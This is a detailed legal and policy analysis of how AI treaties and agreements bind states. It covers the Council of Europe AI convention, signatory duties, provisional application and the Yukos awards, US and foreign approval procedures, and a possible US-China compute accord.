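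Several websites wrongly report that the Council of Europe's AI convention has entered into force. Werner (2024), in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, correctly described the convention's opening for signature, but an August 2025 update gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and listed the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified. According to the register, the United Kingdom, Norway and Moldova have only signed, and France has not signed. *Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* (2026) announced a "critical mass of ratifications" on 7 March 2026, when there were none. *Technology & Policy Insights* describes a nonexistent "Global AI Safety Treaty", which it says has more than 50 ratifications and has been in force since 1 March 2026.

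Readers can quickly check whether a treaty binds a state by looking at the ratification and entry-into-force columns in a treaty register, rather than the number of signatures. Official pages can also mislead. The Council of Europe's website lists the EU among the "Parties", but under the Vienna Convention, a party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it. The EU has consented, but the treaty is not yet in force for it.

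Some of the convention's clauses already apply. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's clauses on signature, ratification, reservations and the depositary's work apply from the adoption of its text, because states could not otherwise use them to join.

Each signatory to the convention must declare how it will deal with private companies, either by applying the convention's main principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures, while the EU declared that it would apply the principles through its existing AI Act. A party can amend its declaration at any time, so a later government could change its approach to private companies without leaving the convention.

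### What a signatory owes before it ratifies

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, and it also binds a new government.

Signing a treaty creates a light duty. Galbraith (2019) reports in *President Trump “Unsigns” Arms Trade Treaty* that this duty is commonly read to mean a signatory must not make its own later compliance impossible or substantially harder.

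A compute accord might require each state to let inspectors examine the records of its large training runs. After signing, a state could keep training models and refuse all inspections until the accord entered into force, because it could still admit inspectors then. Deleting the records would probably violate Article 18, because it would destroy what the inspectors were meant to examine.

Article 18 also covers states that have ratified and are waiting for others, as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The Vienna Convention does not specify how long a delay can last before it is undue. The EU is in a similar position with the AI convention, but the Vienna Convention was written for states, so the EU's duty would have to come from a customary rule.

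### How the United States has "unsigned" treaties

A signatory can end its duty under Article 18 by announcing that it will not join. The United States did this for the first time in 2002, with the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. President Clinton had authorised the signature on 31 December 2000, less than three weeks before leaving office, but said he did not recommend sending the treaty to the Senate until the United States' "fundamental concerns" were satisfied.

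The Bush administration went further. In *Bolton Informs U.N. of U.S. Action on Criminal Court*, Bolton (2002), then under secretary of state, told the UN Secretary-General that the United States "does not intend to become a party to the treaty" and "accordingly" had no legal obligations arising from its signature. He asked for the depositary's lists to reflect this. A UN spokesman said the Secretary-General would follow normal practice and circulate the letter to the states concerned, according to UN News' *US says it will not become party to Rome Statute* (2002).

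President Trump's first administration sent similarly worded letters about the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in January 2017 and about the Arms Trade Treaty on 18 July 2019. John Kerry had signed the arms treaty as secretary of state in September 2013, and President Obama had sent it to the Senate in December 2016.

This last case was unusual because the treaty was still before the Senate. Trump (2019) asked the senators to return it, but Galbraith recounts that they had not done so when the administration wrote to the UN, or two months later. A few American scholars argue that a president cannot unsign a treaty while the Senate has it. Their argument concerns the US Constitution. Under international law, Article 18 requires only that the state make its intention clear, and the letter did that. It would be odd if other governments had to check whether the Senate still had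 the treaty before relying on the letter.

"Unsigning" is a misleading name, because it doesn't remove the signature. Dutch Treaty Database's *The Arms Trade Treaty* still lists the American signature of 25 September 2013, with the 2019 letter below it among the declarations. A later president who wanted to join could probably ratify on the basis of the old signature, since the letter expresses an intention, which a government can change.

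The procedure is much easier than withdrawing from a treaty in force. It took effect without a notice period, and neither letter gave reasons or legal grounds.

### The American signature of September 2024

The United States signed the AI convention on the day it opened for signature, while Joe Biden was president. Trump returned to office four months later. Since then, the register shows no American ratification and no letter like those sent in 2002 and 2019.

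The United States is therefore a signatory but not a party. It does not have to adopt any of the measures in the convention, send reports or submit to its follow-up mechanism. It probably still owes the duty in Article 18 under customary law. The Rome Statute and Arms Trade Treaty letters support this, because both closely follow the article's wording, and disclaiming obligations would have had little point if the signature had created none. However, a cautious government might have sent the letters without conceding that the duty existed.

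It seems doubtful, though arguable, that the United States has already made its intention clear without a letter. Members of the Trump administration have publicly rejected global governance of AI, but a general objection to international AI rules is not a statement about one treaty. The president has also approved two such letters before, so his administration knows how to send one.

Whether the duty survives makes little practical difference. The convention mainly requires parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, and a future government could still adopt them whatever this one repeals. The convention doesn't cover national defence or most research on AI systems not yet available for use, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Only an unusual act would defeat the convention's purpose, such as a treaty in which the United States promised another country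 never to regulate US agencies' use of AI.

The American signature is useful to other governments mainly because it keeps ratification possible. A later administration would not need a new invitation, and an American ratification would count as one of the five. Until then, nobody should plan on American compliance with the convention.

### Provisional application and the Yukos awards

A signature can commit a state to far more if the treaty provides for provisional application, an undertaking to apply it before it enters into force. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to this for all or part of a treaty, either in the text or in some other way. Negotiators like provisional application because parliaments are slow, but it risks letting a government take on the substance of a treaty that its parliament never approves.

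Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, in December 1994, but its parliament never approved ratification. Under Article 45, however, each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally so far as this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". A signatory could opt out by making a declaration when it signed, but Russia did not make one.

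A dispute over Yukos, once Russia's largest private oil company, tested this clause. Between 2003 and 2006 the authorities arrested its leaders, including Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and issued tax demands of more than $24 billion. They auctioned its main production unit, which soon passed to state-owned Rosneft, and Yukos went bankrupt. Three companies that together had held about 61% of its shares brought expropriation claims before arbitrators in The Hague.

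Russia replied that it had never agreed to arbitrate. It argued that, under Russian law, disputes over taxes and state seizures of property belonged in Russian courts, and the executive could not accept a different rule by signature without parliament's approval. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention would normally defeat this defence, but the treaty had made national law relevant, so the judges had to decide how far national law mattered.

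The arbitrators and the two Dutch courts read the clause in three different ways. In interim awards of November 2009, the arbitrators held that it applied to the treaty as a whole, so Russia had to apply every article, including the one on arbitration, because Russian law allowed provisional application in principle. They thought that a state's obligations would otherwise depend on the details of its own legislation, which its partners could hardly be expected to know. The District Court of The Hague later compared the arbitration article separately with Russian law and found a conflict. The Hague Court of Appeal took a middle course, holding that the clause exempted a provision only if national law ruled out the *provisional application* of that treaty or that kind of provision, and that a conflict between the provision and ordinary domestic law was not enough.

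The Court of Appeal's reading prevailed, and it is the most convincing of the three. Under it, the reference to national law still protects a state whose constitution forbids provisional application. But a signatory that has provisionally accepted arbitration cannot escape it on the ground that its ordinary statutes send the same disputes to its own courts.

The arbitrators ordered Russia to pay on 18 July 2014. The High Court of England and Wales' *Hulley v Russia* (2026) gives the exact sums: $39,971,834,360 to Hulley Enterprises, $8,203,032,751 to Veteran Petroleum and $1,846,000,687 to Yukos Universal, plus interest and costs. Together these come to just over $50 billion, after the arbitrators had taken off a quarter because Yukos's own tax frauds had contributed to the losses. Russia then spent more than a decade asking the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, as the judgment recounts:

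| Date | Dutch court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2016 | District Court of The Hague | Set the awards aside because there was no valid arbitration agreement |
| 25 September 2018 | Hague Court of Appeal | Barred Russia from arguing that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration |
| 18 February 2020 | Hague Court of Appeal | Reinstated the awards |
| 5 November 2021 | Supreme Court | Rejected Russia's objections to the arbitrators' authority, but sent the fraud argument to another court |
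| 20 February 2024 | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Rejected the fraud argument as too late, and also as unfounded |
| 17 October 2025 | Supreme Court | Dismissed Russia's last appeal |

The 2021 ruling is the one that matters for provisional application. According to the summary of the Dutch Supreme Court's *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*, the Court of Appeal's decision on the arbitrators' authority had become final, although the title suggests a Russian victory. The next four years of litigation in the Netherlands were about fraud.

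With interest, Russia's debt to Yukos shareholders had passed $65 billion by October 2025, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025). But The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) puts the amount recovered at about $1.9 million, largely from the sale of vodka trademarks. In March 2026 the English High Court rejected nearly all of Russia's objections to enforcement, and Russia appealed. Simson (2026), in *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*, reports that in October the Court of Appeal ordered Russia to provide almost £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost. Dreid (2026), in *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*, reports that an American court paused the parallel case there in November.

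The Council of Europe's AI convention has no clause on provisional application, so its signatories do not face Russia's problem. A future compute or evaluation accord might well have one, because AI changes faster than parliaments ratify. The clause could, for example, require states to report serious incidents from the day of signature, while the rest of the accord waited for ratification. A new government that inherited such an accord would already have obligations under it before parliament voted.

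It could usually stop, though, because Article 25 lets a state end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. A single letter could therefore end both this obligation and the duty under Article 18. But the treaty can slow the exit. Russia gave notice under the Energy Charter Treaty in August 2009, after Yukos had ceased to exist, but the treaty protected surviving investments for another twenty years. Governments could write a similar clause for data centres that foreign companies build while an AI accord applies provisionally, and a later government would have to honour it for as long as it lasted.

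## Which approvals national law requires for an AI agreement

A government may need a vote at home before it can consent to a treaty. International law lets each state decide which agreements need one, so the same AI agreement can require a two-thirds majority in one country and a cabinet decree in another. International law separately governs whether a state can escape an agreement because its government skipped a required vote.

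### Four American routes

An American president can choose between four main ways of making an agreement with another government:

| Route | Vote in Congress | Binding under international law? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present (67 if all attend) | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses, and usually 60 Senate votes to end debate | Yes |
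| Sole executive agreement | None | Yes |
| Political commitment | None | No |

A congressional-executive agreement goes through both houses as an ordinary bill. Congress can authorise it before the president negotiates or approve the finished text afterwards, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Sole Executive Agreements and Their Role in US Law* (2023) explains. If Congress authorised it beforehand, the president does not need a second vote. A simple majority passes the bill, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can hold it up.

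The two routes through Congress require different coalitions. A president with the support of 62 senators and a majority in the House could get a congressional-executive agreement approved, but would lose a treaty vote if every senator attended. With 70 senators but no House majority, only the treaty would pass. In May 1972, Richard Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union on the same day and used a different route for each. The treaty limiting missile defences went to the Senate alone, while both houses approved the interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers.

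Congress can also make the second route easier in advance. Under a series of laws known as trade promotion authority, both houses agreed to vote on free trade agreements without amending them or using debate to block them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) counts 16 free trade agreements between 1985 and 2020. Congress approved all of them by statute, 15 under these rules. The last of these laws expired in July 2021, so a president who wanted the same treatment for an AI agreement would need Congress to pass a new one.

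Mayer Brown quotes an estimate that executive agreements of all kinds make up more than 90 percent of binding US international agreements. Some of them rest on an earlier Senate-approved treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) gives the example of an agreement on criminal jurisdiction over American troops in Japan. The Supreme Court upheld it, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements and had known that this one was planned. An AI treaty could likewise let the parties settle the details of model testing in later agreements, but the Senate has not yet approved such a treaty.

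### What the president can do alone

The Supreme Court's case law on sole executive agreements began with a deal that Franklin Roosevelt made in November 1933, when he recognised the Soviet government. The Soviet Union assigned to the United States its claims to the American assets of Russian companies it had nationalised, and the United States then tried to collect on those claims.

*United States v. Belmont* (1937) concerned money that a Russian metal works had deposited with August Belmont, a private banker in New York. The lower courts had dismissed the claim because they thought that enforcing a Soviet confiscation would offend New York's public policy. The Supreme Court reversed, treating the recognition and the assignment as parts of one transaction, which the president could conclude without the Senate and a state's policy could not override. *United States v. Pink* (1942) applied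 the same reasoning to the New York assets of a Russian insurance company. The court reasoned that the power to settle claims followed from the president's power to decide which foreign governments to recognise.

Both cases set a presidential agreement against the law of a single state. Neither decided that a president could override an act of Congress.

The general test comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. The case did not involve an international agreement,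 but courts have since applied Jackson's categories to such agreements.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) did involve a treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans, because American authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush ordered the state courts to comply. The Texas courts still refused to reopen the case of José Ernesto Medellín, one of the 51, who was on death row for murder.

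The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The Court accepted that the judgment bound the United States under international law. But it held that the treaties behind the judgment were not self-executing, and that a president cannot turn such a treaty into domestic law by memorandum, because only Congress can. It also read *Belmont*, *Pink* and later cases such as *Dames & Moore v. Regan* narrowly, as resting on a long practice, accepted by Congress, of settling claims.

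Under these cases, a president is fairly free to promise what the executive branch itself will do, such as answering a hotline or sharing a government institute's test results, but the cases offer little support for a promise about what private AI companies must do.

A US president might try to override a US state's AI law through an executive agreement with another country. In 2003 the Supreme Court held in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* that valid executive agreements can displace state law, just as treaties can. Relying on that ruling would be risky after *Medellín*, because *Garamendi* concerned insurance claims from the Nazi era, and the court in *Medellín* grouped it with the other claims cases.

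A president's authority to make trade agreements alone is doubtful, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement meant to keep foreign potatoes from being sold as food in the United States, reasoning that this power does not belong to the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that this reasoning may not have been necessary to the result, since the government had also ignored a procedure set by Congress. Even so, a president who promised computer chips to another country would have to take the court's reasoning into account.

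### How the State Department chooses a route

State Department lawyers choose between the binding routes under an internal procedure called Circular 175, named after a circular of 1955. Officials need authorisation before they negotiate or conclude a binding agreement, and their request has to explain the legal authority for it. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual lists eight things to consider:

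- how far the agreement creates commitments or risks for the whole nation
- whether it is meant to affect state laws
- whether it needs further legislation by Congress
- how the United States has made similar agreements before
- what Congress prefers
- how formal the agreement should be
- how long it will last and how soon the parties need it
- what other countries usually do in similar cases

The manual does not rank these considerations, so the department has much freedom. For a cap on training compute, the national risks and the need for legislation would be reasons to involve Congress, and the need for speed would be a reason not to. There is little past practice to consult.

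According to the Congressional Research Service, in practice the department relies most often on statutes, including some that do not mention international agreements. It has also relied on the president's constitutional powers alone, as it did for a security agreement with Ukraine and the agreement establishing the Board of Peace. Courts rarely correct these choices. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, an appeals court dismissed the case as a political question. Congress therefore has to defend its role itself, mostly by withholding the money or legislation that an agreement needs.

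### What the executive has to report

To do that, Congress has to know the agreement exists. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of executive agreements within 60 days after they entered into force. In 2022 Congress extended the act to important non-binding texts, which the law calls "qualifying non-binding instruments", and tightened the reporting timetable.

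Each month the Secretary must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees every text finalised the month before. That includes agreements the United States has signed but that do not yet bind it, so Congress can learn of an agreement in time to stop it. The Secretary must also describe in detail the legal authority for each text. The department must publish most of this material within 120 days after an agreement enters into force or a non-binding text becomes operative.

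A non-binding text qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on American foreign policy. The factors in the department's regulation include whether the text is important to relations with another country and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 seems to qualify easily. If so, the Secretary had to report it to Congress in October, and the department has until about late January 2027 to publish its account of the legal authority.

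A committee's chair or senior opposition member can also bring a text under the act by writing to the Secretary. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did this for the arrangements under which El Salvador detained people the United States had removed, and the Secretary then handed over the diplomatic notes. A committee's senior opposition member can therefore obtain an AI text that the department considers too minor to report, even without the majority's support.

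The act might still not cover the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. If it were a binding oral agreement, the act would require the government to put its substance in writing. The Congressional Research Service finds no similar rule for non-binding oral commitments, and the Shenzhen understanding is most likely one of these. The act also exempts non-binding texts made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

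A military subject does not by itself trigger this exemption. The State Department reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI, for which it cited the president's general power to conduct diplomacy. But the gap between the agreements that exist and those reported is large. Molly Nixon (2026) writes in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements when three law professors sued for its records.

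Compliance is also poor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that nearly a third of the 311 unclassified texts the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025 were late. Congress learned of one agreement almost five months after officials concluded it. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time. A later lawsuit accuses the second Trump administration of failing to post or explain several agreements, including some on economic and defence partnerships in the Middle East. Two of the largest American chip arrangements are in the same region.

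The department faces almost no penalty for reporting late. Molly Nixon proposes that Congress automatically block spending on any agreement reported late until it votes to lift the block. That would give the act some force, but it would have little effect on promises that require no spending. Even if the department reported every agreement fully and on time, Congress would only be informed, because the act does not require it to approve agreements.

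### An incident hotline

An agreement to warn another government about serious AI incidents is the easiest to make of the likely AI agreements. The 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1987 agreement on centres for exchanging notices about missile launches both took effect on signature, and neither went to the Senate as a treaty.

A president could also set up an AI hotline through a sole executive agreement or a political commitment. A hotline concerns communication between governments, which is the core of the president's own powers, and departments could probably pay for it from their existing budgets. It would need no new legislation as long as the government shared only information it already had.

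That limit could make the hotline much less useful, because the first people to notice that a model has behaved dangerously will often work for the company that built it. The president could ask companies to report incidents voluntarily, but the government would need a statute to require reports and penalize companies that fail to make them. A promise to China could not substitute for that statute.

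### A chip-export arrangement

The president can also make a fairly substantial deal on chips without a new law, because Congress gave the executive the power to decide which goods need an export licence and who gets one in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If the president promised a foreign government easier licensing in return for stricter security at its data centres, the Commerce Department could change its rules to match.

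The safest form for this promise is a political commitment. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld an arrangement in which foreign steel producers promised to limit their sales to the United States, on the understanding that the US government would not impose quotas. The court accepted the arrangement because nobody could enforce the promises. The dissenting judge objected that the promises had still been bargained for and still restrained trade, outside the system Congress had created. His objection would apply with some force to a chip deal that bypassed the licensing statute, but much less to one that used it.

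A binding ten-year guarantee of supply would be more vulnerable. The 2018 act gives the executive discretion over exports but does not expressly authorise binding supply agreements. The Congressional Research Service calls trade agreements of this kind "hybrid", because it is unclear how much they rest on the president's own powers and how much on powers Congress has delegated. Members of both parties complained that the administration had bypassed Congress in making the 2023 agreement with Japan on critical minerals. A cautious president would get Congress to authorise the guarantee by statute before making it.

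Some terms would need Congress's approval in any case. The president could not cut tariffs on servers beyond what existing law permits. The government also could not simply sell export licences, because the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Congress could also require a chance to review each agreement. Agreements on civil nuclear cooperation, for example, can't take effect until they have been before Congress for a set period, during which it can pass a resolution against them. Congress would have to pass a law to create a similar rule for AI chips.

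### A cap on training compute with inspections

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power that any company in either country could use to train a model, and to let foreign inspectors visit private laboratories to check. The agreement would need new American legislation.

Most basically, the cap would restrict what private companies do with their own property inside the United States. No existing statute clearly lets the executive limit the size of a training run. Export controls cover technology that leaves the country or passes to foreigners, and emergency economic powers cover dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Neither is well suited to restricting an American company that trains a model in an American data centre. Without a statute, the president would be in much the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952, which the Supreme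 Court held he had no authority to do.

Enforcement would also need a statute, because inspections cost money and a cap without penalties would be weak. According to Mayer Brown, lower courts have held that a treaty provision cannot take effect by itself if it spends public money or creates a crime, because the Constitution reserves those powers to Congress.

The inspections would also have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Inspectors would therefore normally need the company's consent or a warrant. Congress would have to decide which judge could issue a warrant and on what evidence, and who would pay if an inspector leaked trade secrets.

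The United States needed both Senate approval and implementing legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, with conditions that included a warrant for any inspection the owner objected to. Congress did not pass the implementing legislation until October 1998, and inspectors did not reach American companies until 2000. A three-year delay would be a serious problem for an AI agreement because the technology changes so quickly.

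A Senate-approved treaty on compute would therefore need the votes of 67 senators, and then a law passed by both houses to carry it out. A congressional-executive agreement would be quicker, because one bill could approve the agreement, set the penalties and provide for warrants. That bill would need 60 senators and a majority in the House.

The president could not avoid Congress by limiting the cap to military AI. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act forbids the executive to commit the United States to significant limits on its armed forces or armaments except through a treaty or with further authority from Congress. It is debatable whether a military training cluster counts as an armament, but a president who wanted the agreement to last would not want to rely on the argument that it doesn't.

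### The seventeen senators

On 23 September 2026, the day before the leaders' talks in Washington, 17 Democratic senators wrote to President Trump. They asked for a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI models, with technical means of checking compliance. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. Chris Van Hollen led the letter, and Elizabeth Warren and Maria Cantwell also signed it. The senators cited US-Soviet arms agreements as proof that rivals can verify each other's promises.

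The 17 senators who signed were half the 34 needed to block a treaty in a full Senate. Approving a treaty takes 67 votes, and ending debate on a bill usually takes 60. Even with the signatures of all 47 senators who then sat with the Democrats, they would have needed 20 Republicans to approve a treaty or 13 to end debate. Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since January 1967, so a treaty almost always needs votes from both.

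However, signatures on a letter don't reliably predict votes. The senators were asking a Republican president to open negotiations, and some colleagues who did not sign might support a finished text that he endorsed. The Senate approved the New START nuclear weapons treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour, after a long effort by the Obama administration to win them over. Republican senators would be easier to win over for an AI agreement that a Republican had negotiated.

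How much the shortfall matters also depends on the agreement's contents. A hotline or a plan to compare testing methods could go ahead without a vote. A verified pause in private development would face all the same obstacles as a compute cap, and 17 senators are far fewer than it would need.

Some Democrats also had other priorities for the summit. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to advanced American chips and chipmaking equipment. Such restrictions are compatible with a safety agreement, but they would make China less inclined to sign one. Schumer's push suggests that the party had not agreed on what to ask for.

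### Britain, the European Union and Germany

British ministers can ratify most treaties without a vote in Parliament. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, they must first put the treaty before Parliament for 21 days on which both houses sit. They can then ratify it if neither house has voted against it. The Lords can only delay a treaty, because ministers can still ratify it after explaining why. The Commons can block one by repeatedly voting against it, since each vote starts another 21 days. But the government controls most of the Commons timetable, so opponents may struggle to get a vote.

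In exceptional cases, ministers can ratify without waiting, unless either house has already voted against the treaty. The rule does not cover treaties that bind on signature alone, or political commitments, so the government did not have to lay the UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025 before Parliament. It will have to lay the Council of Europe's AI convention before ratifying it.

British courts do not enforce a treaty until Parliament has put it into domestic law. A government that wanted to let foreign inspectors into private AI laboratories would therefore need an act of Parliament. By convention, Parliament passes the act before the government ratifies the treaty, and the vote on that bill is Parliament's main check on such an agreement.

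The European Union concludes treaties under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, authorises the negotiations and the signature, and later decides whether to conclude the treaty. It usually acts by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The European Parliament must consent to several kinds of treaty, including those in fields where it and the Council normally make laws together, as they did with the AI Act.

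The European Parliament voted by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, to let the EU ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the vote as consent to signature, but the EU had already signed. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council approve both the signature and the provisional application of a treaty without Parliament's consent. The EU could therefore take on obligations under a future AI accord before Parliament had voted.

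Germany's constitution requires more from parliament than the British rule. Under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, treaties that regulate the country's political relations or concern subjects of federal legislation need parliament's consent in the form of a federal law, so silence from the Bundestag, the lower house, is not enough. The courts read "political relations" narrowly, as covering matters such as the country's territory, independence and standing among other states. The government can make agreements on more technical matters by itself.

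A German agreement on an AI hotline would probably count as technical. An agreement to cap compute and allow inspections would need a law, because it would impose duties on private companies. A political commitment would need no vote, even on an important subject. In 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had not needed the Bundestag's approval for NATO's new strategy of 1999, because the allies had not amended the NATO treaty. A German government could therefore make major promises about military AI without parliament's approval, as long as they were non-binding.

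### China, Russia and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's constitution gives the decision on "treaties and important agreements" to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. The president then ratifies in line with the committee's decision. A 1990 law on treaty procedure lists what must go to the committee, including political treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese statutes, and any treaty that its parties have agreed is subject to ratification. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many other agreements itself. The Communist Party controls both bodies, so the committee's vote is not an obstacle in the way the Senate's is for an American president.

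Two governments can approve the same text in very different ways, as the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization shows. China proposed the organisation in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The organisation is based in Shanghai and is meant to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026).

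Kazakhstan's government put the agreement online for public comment until 15 July, the day before its deputy prime minister signed it. Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* adds that the organisation's work on governance and standards is to serve only civilian purposes. This limit probably made the agreement easier to approve, since treaties on arms and defence often need a parliamentary vote.

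The Chinese ministry announced that the countries became founding members by signing, but China and Russia both took a further step, which suggests that signing alone did not bind them. On 6 November the Standing Committee approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman announced that China was the first to approve it. By then 38 countries had become founding members, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

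The spokesman used the Chinese word *pizhun*, which can mean either legislative approval or ratification. After the committee's vote, China still had to give the depositary formal notice of its consent. The depositary is China's own government, so one part of the Chinese state would be notifying another.

Russia did not involve its parliament. Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree in which the government accepted the agreement. Татар-информ's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* adds that the decree ordered the foreign ministry to notify China. If the agreement lets states consent by notification, that notice bound Russia, and the decree only gave domestic permission to send it.

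A 1995 Russian federal law allows this. It lets the cabinet accept agreements between governments on matters within its powers. Parliament must ratify others, including treaties that require changes to federal law, treaties on disarmament, and those on joining an international organisation that can make decisions binding on Russia. By using a decree, the cabinet implicitly took the view that the new organisation cannot bind Russia and that joining it requires no change to federal law.

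Russia's parliament approved a railway agreement with China in the same month. 72news.ru's *Путин подписал закон о ратификации соглашения с Китаем о строительстве ж/д пути* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin signed a law ratifying a deal to build a second main track across the border at Zabaikalsk. This too was an agreement between the two governments, signed in Beijing in May and sent to the Duma, the lower house, in September. Russian law thus required more approval for a railway track than for an organisation meant to help govern AI worldwide, most likely because the railway needed rules that depart from federal law or because the two governments had agreed on ratification. An adviser should therefore look at an agreement's legal effects before its political importance.

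It is less clear who signed for Russia. The Chinese ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration. Парламентская газета's *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026) names Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, whose ministry the cabinet had instructed to sign. This hardly matters now, because Russia's later acceptance would cure any defect in the signature.

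Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date on which both the agreement and the Russian decree take effect. The date fits the decree better, since Russian government decrees commonly take effect seven days after publication. The agreement's entry into force depends on how many consents it requires and how many China has received as depositary. A Russian decree cannot bring a treaty among 38 countries into force. On 9 November the Chinese spokesman still described the organisation as in preparation.

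## Whether missing parliamentary approval releases the state

In 1923 Taft rejected the claim to an oil concession granted by Tinoco's government because Costa Rica's full Congress had not approved it. A treaty is much harder to undo on that ground. A state cannot use its own law as an excuse for not performing a treaty, except under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, which is narrow. No international court appears to have released a state under that article.

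New governments still find the argument attractive because, if the state's consent was invalid, it never owed the obligation, whereas a state that withdraws accepts that it was bound until the day it left.

### What Article 46 requires

Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not claim that its consent to a treaty is invalid because it was given in breach of the state's internal law, unless the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance about competence to conclude treaties.

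Competence here means who may commit the state, and with whose approval. A constitutional clause that requires parliament to approve treaties is clearly a rule about competence, but a rule about what the government may do to its citizens or companies is not, on the ordinary meaning of the words. If a minister promises foreign inspectors access to private AI laboratories without a warrant, the constitution may forbid the state to keep that promise. That makes the treaty hard to perform, but it doesn't show that the minister lacked the power to conclude it.

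The requirement that the violated rule be of fundamental importance is usually easy to meet. The ICJ regards rules on who can sign treaties for a state as constitutional rules of fundamental importance. An internal procedure, such as the State Department's Circular 175, would probably not qualify.

Most pleas fail because the breach was not manifest. Article 46 defines a manifest breach as one that would be "objectively evident" to any state acting in good faith and in accordance with normal practice. The test is therefore whether a reasonable foreign ministry could have seen the violation when the treaty was made. Knowing the rule is not enough, because a ministry may know that another state's parliament must approve some treaties and still be unable to tell whether this treaty was one of them.

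The Convention has no express rule on who must prove that these conditions are met. The negative wording ("may not invoke ... unless") implies that the burden falls on the state that wants to escape the treaty, and Kwadam (2025), in *Judicial Insularity at a Diplomatic Cost*, reads it the same way. On this reading, the treaty stands if the evidence is evenly balanced.

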